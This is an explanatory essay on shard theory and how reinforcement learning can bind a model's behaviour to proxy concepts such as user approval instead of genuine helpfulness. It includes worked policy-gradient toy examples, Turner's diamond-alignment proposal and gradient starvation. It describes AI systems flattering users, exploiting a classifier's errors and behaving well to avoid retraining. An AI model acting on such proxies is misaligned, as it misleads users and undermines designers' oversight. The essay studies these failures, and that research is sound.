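# Shard theory and the gap between knowing and caring: how reinforcement can tie an AI's values to proxy concepts

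## Knowing, caring and what shard theory says about values

Shard theory is an account of how a learning system, whether a brain or an artificial neural network, comes to have values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in a 2022 essay. They claim that values grow out of reinforcement. In their account, when a piece of thinking leads to a reward, learning strengthens it, and after enough repetitions it becomes a standing influence on what the person or machine does in similar situations. They call such an influence a shard. Their essay is about people, but they wrote it for researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the aims their designers intend. Engineers also train AI systems with rewards and would like to predict what values will result.

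An old worry in that field is that a machine might understand what people value without caring about it. An example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* illustrates this knowing–caring gap. A designer asks a powerful machine to make people smile, and it acts directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry, leaving their lives no happier. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom's view is that a machine clever enough to do this would know what the designer meant. But its goal is smiles, and knowing what the designer had in mind gives it no reason to pursue that instead.

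The example relies on a picture of the mind as two separate parts, a store of knowledge with the machinery for using it, and a goal. Nora Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, call these parts the "goal-achieving engine" and the "goal slot", terms they take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. If a new goal is put in the slot, the engine immediately starts working on it with all its knowledge intact. On this classical picture, the gap between knowing and caring needs no special explanation, because learning improves the engine without changing what is in the slot.

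Language models changed the argument but did not settle it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building comes true in a way no sane person would want. When GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, handled everyday requests with common sense, some readers concluded that the problem was easy after all. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* paraphrases the reply from Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said their argument had always been that the hard part was getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024 making a similar point.

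Language models did change the order of events. In the older stories, designers had to write down a goal before the machine understood much, so the goal was crude, and by the time the machine knew better, it had no motive to correct it. A language model learns human concepts first. Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that current systems have to grasp what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean at a very early stage, though he adds that one can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. Designers can now start shaping a system's conduct after it has learned the right concepts. How much this helps depends on how training ties concepts to action, which is the part of the problem shard theory addresses.

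### Two ways of learning

A neural network computes with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them. In reinforcement learning, the network's way of turning what it observes into actions is called its policy. The network acts, something gives the result a score, called the reward, and the training rule changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is an input to the training rule, and the network need not perceive it, let alone want it.

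Self-supervised learning requires no scorer. The network predicts one part of its data from another, and the training rule reduces the error. A language model, for example, predicts the next fragment of text from the fragments before it. Developers commonly train a language model on prediction for a long time and then train it with reinforcement. In a June 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Pope said that most of a model's cognition comes from prediction, with a little reinforcement on top to direct it. He thinks people are much the same, except that a brain receives both signals together throughout life. In *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell argues that a capable system would need both because rewards come too seldom, and carry too little information, to build real competence in a complicated environment from a random start.

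Learning to predict gives a system a world model, which is the set of concepts and predictions it has learned, whether or not they motivate it to act. A concept here is any internal representation the system uses to model or predict something, such as "diamond" or "the user is pleased".

### Shards and the assumptions behind them

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, illustrates the theory with friendship. When a friend smiles, a person's reward circuitry fires. In a step called credit assignment, the brain then credits some of its recent thoughts for the reward and strengthens them, such as the decision to see the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts come more readily the next time the friend is nearby. Over time the person develops a "friendship-shard", which pushes them towards company when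 the friend is around and is otherwise inactive.

A shard is a learned influence on decisions, built by similar past reinforcement and active in some contexts. Pope and Turner count any such influence as a value, even a weakness for doughnuts, which makes the term broader than it is in ordinary speech. Udell describes the simplest shards as circuits that respond to one kind of input with one fixed routine. Large shards may become much more capable, and Udell and Noosphere89, in the Alignment Forum's reference entry on the theory, suggest that some could be worth modelling as parties to a negotiation.

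One of Pope and Turner's three assumptions about the brain is that it learns most of its circuits from scratch. Genes lay out the large regions, but the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random. On AXRP, Pope allowed for exceptions such as the heartbeat, the flinch from pain and infants' tendency to look at faces. If the assumption holds, genes cannot easily wire a learned concept such as "my friend is happy" to a motive, because nothing fixes in advance where in the brain that concept will form.

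Another assumption is that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. It constantly predicts what it will sense next, from the outside world and from its own body, and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong.

The remaining assumption is reinforcement. Simple inborn circuits, such as a sugar detector, produce rewards, and a reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. Pope adds that whatever regularly comes before a reward tends to become rewarding itself, as a sound does for a dog that has always heard it just before a treat.

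Heredity is the weakest point in this account. Twins who grow up apart turn out alike in many of their preferences, which is odd if genes specify so little. When Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Pope on this, Pope said he expects genes to account for about half of most behavioural traits, but mainly through the reward circuitry. For example, someone whose genes make sugar more rewarding grows up with a sweet tooth. That explanation works well for sweets, but when Filan asked about how often people pray, Pope could only speculate that genes might make the feeling of awe more rewarding for some people. He conceded that this was one of the harder cases.

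Shard theorists have openly said the theory is unfinished. Udell wrote in 2022 that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out". *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) classed it as a theory of how human values form and a frame for thinking about alignment, but not as a theory of how values form in artificial agents, because it did not yet make enough concrete, formal predictions.

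### Why the gap seemed to close

If shard theory is roughly right, the classical picture is wrong to place an AI's motives in a separate goal slot, because no such slot exists. Belrose and Pope argue that training would not normally produce one. A machine with interchangeable goals has to carry knowledge for every goal it might someday receive, which is inefficient, and engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for its task than by assembling it from reusable modules. They expect a trained system to be a collection of habits of thought triggered by context, and observers may or may not find it useful to ascribe a goal to it.

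Belrose and Pope also argue that even if a system contains an explicit objective, the system as a whole may not pursue it. Their example is a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. Given more and more plans to choose from, the planner would pick ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room endlessly and never to operate, rather than start blackmailing the administration to prevent lawsuits. Belrose and Pope offer this as reassurance about scheming, and on that point it is persuasive. It is less reassuring about other failures, because the planner relies on features that accompanied safe plans in its training data and patients do not get their operations as a result.

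Shard theory also holds that caring about something uses the same representation as understanding it. A person who has never cared about cricket may still have a good concept of it, and can follow a conversation about a match and predict how a fan will take the result. For a fan, thinking about a match also changes their plans for the weekend. The theory attributes this difference to binding, which attaches a decision influence to a concept so that the concept's activity changes what the system does. According to Udell, a network cannot contain a shard that responds to a concept the network does not represent anywhere.

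Pope takes the overlap further and finds values in prediction itself. He said on AXRP that if you ask people how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they first think of plans in which a fire crew brings her out. They don't have to filter out a plan in which the building explodes and throws her body clear. Similarly, if you ask people what will happen to a population of beetles when experimenters penalise groups that breed too fast, they tend to predict that the beetles will nobly restrain themselves. That prediction is biologically wrong, and Pope argues that human values have influenced it. He distinguishes this tendency of values to shape predictions from the ability to compare two plans and prefer one, and he counts both as parts of what people mean by values. A system that learned to predict human writing would presumably acquire much of this tendency, so its first ideas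 about what to do would already lean towards what people want.

Together, these points suggested a hopeful view in which a system learns concepts through prediction, no separate goal stands in the way, and some well-chosen reinforcement ties its behavior to those concepts. On this view, Bostrom's machine, which understands perfectly but has an unrelated goal, begins to look like a product of the two-part picture that separates understanding from goals.

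### Where it can open again

A value needs a concept to attach to, as Udell says, but a system can have a concept without attaching any value to it. In Pope and Turner's account, prediction builds the world model and reward builds the values. A concept becomes part of the world model by improving predictions. It can motivate action only if it also plays some part in thinking that a reward then strengthens, and many concepts never do. For example, a language model that has read about astrology can write a horoscope on request without using astrology to plan its own work.

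An experiment that Pope recounts on AXRP shows that an animal's motives can change while its knowledge stays the same. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, even though all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. They already knew where the salt was, and the internal change led them to use that knowledge to approach the sprayer instead of avoiding it.

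The rats are also a problem for the simplest version of shard theory, since no reward in their lifetimes had taught them to seek salt. Pope and the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes both explain this by proposing that genes supply a predictor for salt in the mouth. Learning connects that predictor to the rat's concept of the sprayer, and when the body runs short of salt, an inborn rule uses the connection to make the sprayer attractive. So reward is not the only way to tie a value to a concept. But evolution had to build this other mechanism, and an AI system's designers would have to build some counterpart.

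Binding matters more in a language model because its training text covers what people value in enormous detail. The text also covers things like what flatters a reader and what examiners look for in an answer. Suppose human raters reward a model for helpful replies. While composing them, the model may well have represented both "this will leave the user better off" and "this will please the user", and the reward could bind its behaviour to either. If the reward binds it to the second, the model acts on a proxy concept, one that went along with reward in training but differs from what the designers intended. The model still understands what would leave the user better off, but that understanding has no effect on what it does.

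This gap would be between concepts in a single network that influence behaviour and concepts that don't. Because shards are active only in certain contexts, the gap could also be narrow in one situation and wide in another. Belrose and Pope would resist describing it in terms of a hidden true goal. They hold that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. Even if they are right, researchers can still look for systems that correctly describe what people want but do something else in some of the situations they actually meet.

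Whether such systems arise depends on which of the many concepts active at the time of a reward becomes tied to action, and on what determines whether it is the intended concept or another one active alongside it. If a system can fully learn what people value and still end up acting on something that merely accompanied reward, does shard theory still have the gap between knowing and caring that it was supposed to avoid?

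## How a reward changes which concepts move the system

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby has a few inborn reflexes and a circuit that produces a reward when sugar touches its tongue. One day a pouch happens to be in front of it. The baby flails, grabs the pouch and gets juice in its mouth, which triggers the reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the connections that just produced the grab, so the baby is a little more likely to reach for a pouch the next time one appears.

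At first this is little more than a reflex, but it becomes more capable as the baby's world model improves. Once the baby has learned that objects still exist when out of sight, a pouch behind its back can activate the same concept, and the sugar that follows strengthens turning round. Eventually the baby can compare plans. Pope and Turner describe the juice-shard at this stage as "bidding", which means it pushes towards plans in which the world model predicts juice, and perhaps against plans without any.

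Pope and Turner argue that the shard attaches to juice, rather than to the sugar circuit that delivered each reward, because of the order in which the baby learns the concepts. When the first rewards came, the baby had at least a crude concept of the pouch, and that concept was active as it reached out. It had no concept of its own reward circuit, so credit assignment could not tie the grab to one. By the time the child is old enough to read about the brain, the juice-shard already influences its plans, and stimulating the circuit with an electrode would not lead to juice. In a set of slides on what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx separates two roles that theorists expect reward to play, which are to provide update signals and to be what the agent tries to achieve. In the baby, the sugar circuit provides the update signals, while juice is what the baby tries to get.

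The explanation works because the baby does not yet have a concept of reward. A language model already has concepts of praise, exam marks and reward when reinforcement learning starts, so the order of learning does not protect it in the same way. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) acknowledged that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations, and that he had not yet tried to analyse how.

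An example in the same essay shows what might happen to a learner that does have the concept of reward. Someone goes out for pizza with friends after work, takes a bite and gets a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby", none of which is about reward. If the person had instead gone along thinking about how rewarding the pizza was going to be, the same reward would have strengthened that thought and made them a bit more inclined to do things for the reward. Turner adds in a footnote that this person would also have been thinking about where the shop was, so the update would not strengthen reward-focused thinking alone.

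### The update rule

So far this is a story about brains, told in English. For artificial networks there is an equation to check it against. Many of the methods that developers use to train language models with reinforcement are policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely in the situations where the system took them. Their basic rule is:

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

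The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the size of each step.

The advantage measures how much better the action turned out than some baseline. If it is positive, the update makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways to choose the baseline. One is to have a language model write several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's score with the average score of the others. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, each answer that scored 1 has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each that scored 0 has an advantage of 0 − 2/3 = −2/3.

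The gradient contains one number for each weight in the network, which measures how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to that weight would affect the log-probability of the action the system took. The logarithm makes long sequences manageable, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time. The logarithm also gives rare actions a larger push each time they occur, which compensates for their rarity.

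The rule comes from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which named its family of algorithms REINFORCE. Williams proved that the weight changes it makes, averaged over the randomness in the system's choices and its surroundings, go in a direction that raises the expected reward. Every unit receives the same single number, and each weight changes according to its own term in the gradient, so the network does not have to calculate or store an estimate of that direction.

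The equation gives a weight credit according to how much it could have changed the probability of the action, whether or not the computation it belongs to had anything to do with the action turning out well. The equation has no step that picks out which of the day's thoughts deserve the reward, although the pizza story makes it sound as if there is one.

In language models the credit can be especially coarse. A grader typically scores a whole answer, and Lambert explains that methods without a separate value network give every token in the answer the same advantage. If an answer to a medical question opens with a compliment and then gives a correct diagnosis, a good score multiplies the updates for both by the same factor. Over many answers, the updates for compliments will tend to cancel out if compliments do not affect the score, because they will appear in below-average answers as often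 as in above-average ones. The updates will not cancel out if compliments raise the score.

### Two concepts and two rewards

A very small policy illustrates how the rule affects concepts. It decides only whether to do what someone has asked. Two concepts feed into the decision, "this helps the person" and "the person will approve", and each has an activity, a number for how strongly the network represents it at that moment. The policy multiplies each activity by a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability with an S-shaped function, σ. This function maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. If x is the two activities and w is the two weights, the probability that the policy does what was asked is π = σ(w·x).

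When this policy acts, the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − π)x. Williams derived the same result for what he called a Bernoulli-logistic unit, which outputs 1 or 0 with a probability given by the logistic curve. The factor 1 − π makes the change larger when the action was unlikely, and the factor x makes each concept's weight grow in proportion to how active that concept was.

Suppose that during training the concept "this helps the person" is active at 0.4 and the concept "the person will approve" is active at 1.0, perhaps because approval is easier to predict. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate and the advantage are both 1. If the policy does not act, it gets no reward and neither weight changes.

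At the start w·x is 0, so the policy acts half the time. The first time it acts, it gets a reward, and the update adds 0.5 × (0.4, 1.0) to the weights, making them 0.2 and 0.5. Now w·x is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.58, and σ(0.58) is about 0.64. The second rewarded action therefore adds about 0.36 × (0.4, 1.0), bringing the weights to about 0.34 and 0.86.

The policy then meets a case where helping would annoy the person, such as when a doctor has to give unwelcome advice. "This helps the person" is fully active at 1.0, and "the person will approve" is at −1.0. The total is 0.34 − 0.86 = −0.52, so the policy helps only about 37% of the time.

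| Rewarded actions so far | Weight on "this helps the person" | Weight on "the person will approve" | Chance of helping in the training situation | Chance of helping when it brings disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 64% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 73% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 2.09 | 92% | 22% |

The policy's representation that its action would help is stronger in the new case than it ever was in training, but the policy is still less likely to help. This is a small example of the gap between knowing and caring. The helping concept has some influence, since its weight is positive and rising, but the approval concept's opposing influence is stronger. More training of the same kind makes the problem worse. After ten rewarded actions, the policy helps 92% of the time in the situation its designers can observe and 22% of the time in the other one.

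Reward alone did not determine this outcome. In the training situation only the total affects behavior, so a policy with weights of about 2.49 and 0 would help 73% of the time and earn the same reward as the one with 0.34 and 0.86. When helping brings disapproval, that first policy would help 92% of the time. The update rule produced 0.34 and 0.86 because both weights started at zero and always changed in proportion to the concepts' activities, 0.4 to 1.0.

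The starting point therefore also matters. Suppose earlier training had already given the helping concept a weight of 1. The policy would then help despite disapproval 73% of the time before any reward, and 64% of the time after the same two rewarded actions. The rewards would still make it less likely to help, but it would start from a much better position. This is roughly what Pope hopes for when he argues that learning to predict human writing already inclines a system towards what people want.

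### Activity at the moment of decision

In policy gradient methods, the x in the update is a concept's activity at the moment of decision, not when the reward arrives. Suppose the person smiles ten seconds after the decision, and "the person is pleased" becomes active along with the reward. That late activity adds nothing to the update for the earlier decision, which depends instead on the expectation of a smile when the decision was made. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its teaching pages on reinforcement learning, proves that rewards received before an action contribute zero on average to the gradient for that action, so a programmer can leave them out.

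The reward only scales the change in the weights. If the advantage in the first update had been 2 instead of 1, the weights would have gone to 0.4 and 1.0 instead of 0.2 and 0.5, in the same proportion. A designer who gives larger rewards for helpful behaviour, hoping to make the system care more about helping, gets the same mixture of motives sooner.

A concept can gain influence from a reward it did nothing to bring about, provided it was active at the time and had an adjustable connection to the action. When the policy made its first decision, both weights were zero, so neither concept affected the choice, which was effectively random. The update still gave both concepts some influence.

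Turner originally wrote in his essay that, in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the antecedent computations that led to it. On 15 November 2022, about ten weeks after the shard theory essay appeared, he added a note that this is not true in general. In the revised essay, he writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and thereby carves "cognitive grooves" into the agent.

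The correction affected Turner's argument that an agent which doesn't think about reward before getting it will not become a reward optimizer, his term for an agent that would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. He had reasoned that there would be no reward-oriented computations for credit assignment to reinforce. In the new text, a person might idly think that pizza will be rewarding while an unrelated routine moves the slice to their mouth, and credit assignment might connect the two into a new motive. He still thought the most direct way to become a reward optimizer was to already be making decisions for the sake of reward.

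The baby example still holds after this correction, because the baby's concept of the pouch was active when it grabbed, and it had no concept of the sugar circuit. But the correction removes a safeguard from shard theory. On the old account, designers could take some comfort if a system's decisions had never yet depended on a proxy concept, because reinforcement would have had nothing to strengthen. On the corrected account, reinforcement may strengthen the proxy concept just because the system was representing it when it acted.

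### How training builds new concepts

The two concepts are fixed inputs in the small policy, but in a deep network lower layers compute them, and training changes those layers too. Williams showed that REINFORCE combines naturally with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a many-layered network affects the output. The update for each weight feeding into a concept is then the product of the learning rate, the advantage, 1 − π, the concept's weight on the decision, the slope of the concept's response, and the activity of the input to that weight.

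Because the concept's own weight is one of those factors, concepts that already influence the decision change the most. After the first update in the example, "the person will approve" has a weight of 0.5 and "this helps the person" has 0.2, so other things being equal, the weights feeding into the approval concept get a push two and a half times as large. The push makes the concept more active in similar situations, so it gets more credit the next time, and its early lead can grow in both activity and weight.

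The same process can change what a concept responds to. Turner gives the example of someone who already runs from wolves. If a bear frightens this person, learning can extend the old response to large furry animals in general, which takes less change than building a fear of bears from nothing. He suspects that networks also learn most easily by using the abstractions they already have.

Reinforcement can also produce new features. Turner gives the example of an agent learning to solve mazes. In some runs moving right takes it to the exit, and in others there is a wall on the right. An update computed over many runs favours weights that make moving right likely in the first case and unlikely in the second, which requires the network to distinguish exits from walls. The network may have had no feature for this at the start. Image classifiers, which start with random weights, acquire their features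 in much the same way. So a network that lacks the intended concept can acquire it during reinforcement learning, and it can also acquire a proxy concept that nobody thought of.

How far an update spreads to another situation depends on what the network represents in common between the two. Turner refers here to the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one input changes the output for another. For the two-concept policy, the kernel is the overlap between the concepts' activities in the two situations, calculated by multiplying each concept's two activities and adding the products. Between the training situation and the one with disapproval, the overlap is 0.4 × 1.0 + 1.0 × (−1.0) = −0.6. Because the overlap is negative, each reward for helping in training made the policy less likely to help someone who would disapprove.

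Real networks seldom store a concept like "this helps the person" as a single number just before the decision. They usually spread it over many units that also help represent other things, and one update changes all of those units at once. Turner conceded that gradients may not translate well into English phrases like "be more likely to eat pizza in similar situations", and that he was not certain his model was right. The arithmetic shows that the rule can leave a system understanding one thing and acting on another, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in a large language model.

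### Algorithms that predict or plan

In a September 2023 note, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with an explicit model of the world. Other algorithms tie concepts to action differently, and some policy gradient methods have additional components.

One such part is a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given point. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the best-known method for training chatbots on human feedback, uses one during training to give each token its own advantage. If the value function is accurate, more of the credit goes to the parts of an answer that raised its expected score. Lambert also describes a limit on how much PPO can gain by changing an action's probability in a single update, and a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. These devices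 change how much credit each decision gets and how far the model can move, but not how the gradient divides the credit for a decision among concepts.

Rewards have a different effect when the system uses the value function itself to choose actions. Algorithms like Q-learning train a network to predict the future reward for each possible action, and the system then mostly picks the action with the highest prediction. Prediction error drives the learning, so learning stops once the prediction is right. Suppose such a learner has the same two concepts, starts from zero, and trains on the familiar situation until it correctly predicts a reward of 1 for helping. Its weights end up at about 0.34 and 0.86, which happen to match the other policy's weights after two rewards. That policy chooses at random, with odds set by its weights, while this learner picks the action with the higher prediction.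 When the person would disapprove, it predicts −0.52 for helping, so if it predicts 0 for doing nothing, it never helps.

Mathematicians have proved that some value-learning algorithms will find the best possible policy for their reward, but these proofs do not rule out proxies in practice. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps an estimate for every state of the world and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world would be hugely rewarding, that value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to get the drug. He points out that the conditions for such a guarantee, such as trying every action in every situation, do not hold outside small problems. People do not explore that thoroughly, and a machine that did would soon destroy itself. A learner that has never been in a situation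 where helping brings disapproval has had no chance to correct its estimate of the value of helping there.

Planning algorithms use a model of the world to predict the results of different actions, and their choice depends on what scores those results. In Turner's example, an agent has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry it found and now stands before a maze containing a blueberry that would give it a reward of 100. He argued that a thoughtful agent might foresee that the blueberry would retrain it to seek blueberries, and would stay away because that future has fewer raspberries. In the comments on Turner's essay, Jacob Cannell called this a bizarre combination of abilities. If the agent can predict how the reward will change it, he wrote, it can also predict the reward, and a sensible planner would seek it. He bet that EfficientZero, an existing program that plans with a learned model,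 would take the blueberry.

Cannell and Turner are describing two different agents. If the planner scores futures by the reward it predicts, Cannell is right, and the agent's behaviour will depend on its beliefs about reward. If the planner scores futures with learned evaluations tied to concepts like "raspberry", Turner's agent is at least possible, and a proxy concept used this way could steer the system through plans quite unlike anything it did in training. In practice, many planners combine the two methods. Byrnes, also commenting on Turner's essay, was reluctant to generalise about reinforcement learners because they are so diverse.

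The amount of reinforcement can also depend on the algorithm. In the two-concept example, every rewarded action adds something to the weights, however reliable the policy has become. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* examines a different way to calculate the advantage, under which it falls to zero once the system's estimates of value are consistent with the rewards. In its example with two possible completions, "party" and "wedding", the rewards add a fixed amount to the scores that the model gave each word before training, and then the updates stop. Such a rule preserves more of what the model learned from prediction, whether or not it was worth keeping.

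Finally, the training algorithm alone does not determine what kind of system it produces. Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. The network learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely. But if the network has a memory, receives its recent rewards as an input, and trains on many rounds in which the reward moves, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures, with no further change to its weights. Both networks learned by the same model-free rule, but the second learned to track where the reward is because that information helped it choose the rewarded lever during training.

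## Why one concept wins over the others that accompany reward

A policy gradient update can increase the influence of every concept that was active when the model acted, so the same reward may strengthen many concepts. Which of them ends up steering the model depends on how much each one is strengthened relative to the others, and on whether later training reverses any of that increase.

The more strongly a concept is active, the faster it gains weight, which is why approval outpaced helping in the two-concept policy. A concept that is available when the rewards begin can also absorb most of the learning before competing concepts have formed. Simplicity matters too, because training tends to find a small change, such as connecting one existing concept to one action, before it finds one that needs several steps of computation. Concepts that always appear together in training earn the same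 rewards, so training can reward one without the other only in situations where just one appears.

### A robot that learns to approach diamonds

Turner drew on all four of these in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a 2022 essay about how someone might train an AI to make lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values while still testing whether designers can aim a system at something in particular. The story is concrete enough to check step by step, though he acknowledged making up the details and thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language modelling than from the training he described.

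The designers begin with a large network trained to predict images and text, with more material about diamonds than usual. They then train it to imitate people in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the time reinforcement starts, the network should already have a "diamond" concept much like a person's. The designers put the network in a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. Turner expects the policy gradient mostly to make a simple change, roughly "if there is a diamond nearby, move towards it", because the diamond concept is strongly active and already available to link to movement.

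Several other simple rules would earn the same rewards at first. Turner mentions "go to gems", "go to shiny objects" and "go to objects". To weaken these rules, the designers replace the diamond with other things and penalise the robot for approaching them. Turner gives six example scenarios, and most of those with a penalty count against an obvious rival rule.

| What is in front of the robot | Result of approaching | Rival concept that loses influence |
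|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Reward | None |
| A sapphire | Penalty | "Gem" |
| Nothing | No reward | None |
| Five chairs | Penalty | "Object" |
| A white shiny object that is not a diamond | Penalty | "Shiny thing" |
| A small object that is not a diamond | Penalty | "Small thing" |

Turner would run these trials early, while the robot's behaviour is still close to reflex and it knows nothing about its own training, so it could not yet approach the right objects merely to keep its designers from changing it. He suggests researchers could also check which of the network's features a diamond activates, and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. He can accept an occasional mistaken reward, but systematic errors in the labels would favour the concept of the labeller's judgement over that of a diamond.

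He also suggests putting a label reading "diamond" under the stone, so that the diamond concept is more active when the reward comes. That should help, but the word "diamond" would then accompany every reward too, so the designers would have to put the same label under some of the chairs.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected the training to go wrong at this stage. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he predicted that the robot would acquire many smaller goals about things like glittering objects, stones cut in certain styles, and being near diamonds "rather than" there being diamonds. Turner asked why it was "rather than" and not "in addition to". He agreed that the diamond-shard might not form properly, and called this one of the main ways he expected the story to fail. But he thought fairly simple interventions would plausibly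 fix it.

The six scenarios deal with part of Soares's list. They separate diamonds from glittering things, but they always reward the robot for getting close to a diamond, so they don't separate being near diamonds from causing more of them to exist. A commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that arguably none of the proposed training rewards creating diamonds. Turner's finished AI has several diamond-related values, including being near diamonds, seeing them, acquiring them and producing them. He does not need the diamond-shard to be the only shard, as long as it is powerful. But if a designer wanted the AI to make diamonds, it would matter a good deal which of these values most influenced its decisions.

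### Contrast trials in the two-concept policy

The same kind of trial works on the two-concept policy, which after two rewarded actions had a weight of about 0.34 on "this helps the person" and about 0.86 on "the person will approve". Suppose someone now asks it to praise a bad business plan. The approval concept is active at 1.0 and the helping concept at 0. The designers penalise the policy for complying, so the advantage is −1.

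The total is 0.86, so the policy offers the praise about 70% of the time. When it does, the update subtracts 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 from the approval weight, leaving 0.56. The policy now offers the praise about 64% of the time, and the next penalty subtracts 0.36, leaving 0.20. The helping weight stays at 0.34 throughout because the helping concept is inactive.

| Penalised actions so far | Weight on "the person will approve" | Chance of helping in the training situation | Chance of helping when it brings disapproval |
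|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 73% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 67% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 58% | 54% |

Two penalties raise the chance of helping despite disapproval from 37% to 54%, although the policy never trained on that situation. They also make it less likely to help in the ordinary case, where its tendency to help came mostly from approval. A third penalty would overshoot, taking the approval weight to about −0.25, and the policy would become less likely to do things because people like them.

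Mixing in more ordinary rewarded trials corrects this. If the two situations continue to occur equally often, the helping weight keeps rising, and the approval weight moves towards about minus one-fifth of the helping weight. This slight aversion to approval keeps the policy from giving empty praise, since this simple policy has no other way to lower its odds of acting. The policy then helps in nearly every case where the helping concept is fully active, including those where the person will disapprove.

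The method depends on someone recognising approval as a possible proxy and finding cases where approval and helping do not occur together. Listing everything that accompanies a good answer to a difficult question is much harder than putting a sapphire in front of a robot.

### How early learning starves later learning

The small policy also shows why a concept gains more weight if it becomes active early. After ten rewarded actions without any contrast trials, the policy helps 92% of the time in the training situation, so the factor 1 − π has fallen to about 0.08. If a third concept first became active at that point, even at full strength, its first reward would add only 0.08 to its weight, compared with the 0.50 that approval gained from its first reward. In methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, learning can stop, because once every answer earns the same score, every advantage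 is zero.

Researchers call this gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term, describes a network that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose brightness the researchers had altered to reveal the answer. The photographs still showed whiskers and the shapes of the animals, but brightness was a far more frequent clue, and the network did not learn the others.

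*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues, analyzes mathematically how learning one feature can hinder a network from learning others. The paper studies cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. With this loss, the gradient from each example shrinks as the network becomes confident of the right answer. Once the network can classify an example using one feature, that example contributes little to learning any other. For a simplified network with two linked features, the paper proves that increasing the strength of the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

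One of their experiments used handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The researchers coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the class label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that classified by digit shape alone could score at most 75%. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test. Adding a penalty on large outputs raised the score to 68.4%. The penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident in one feature that it stops learning others. The researchers tuned the method using the test data, so a designer without that data could not count on the same score.

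The network trained with the penalty still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks were right just 9.4% of the time, which means both had learned the misleading clue. But the network with the penalty had also learned the shapes, and its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape usually determined its answer when both were present.

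The same paper makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which a network trains on a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network can learn either to play chess or to follow the arrows, and once it follows them perfectly, nothing in the book pushes it to learn chess. Pezeshki and colleagues consider learning the arrows harmless in itself, and think the problem is that the network never learns to play. Starvation bears on Turner's question to Soares because it is a reason to expect glittering things "rather than" diamonds. A network that already earns its reward through one concept gets little push to use another.

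Unlike the chess network, a pretrained model may have learned a great deal about chess from prediction before it saw the arrows, and reinforcement need not erase that knowledge. Starvation would then affect only the connection between the model's knowledge and its choice of moves, so the model could explain the game and still follow the arrow.

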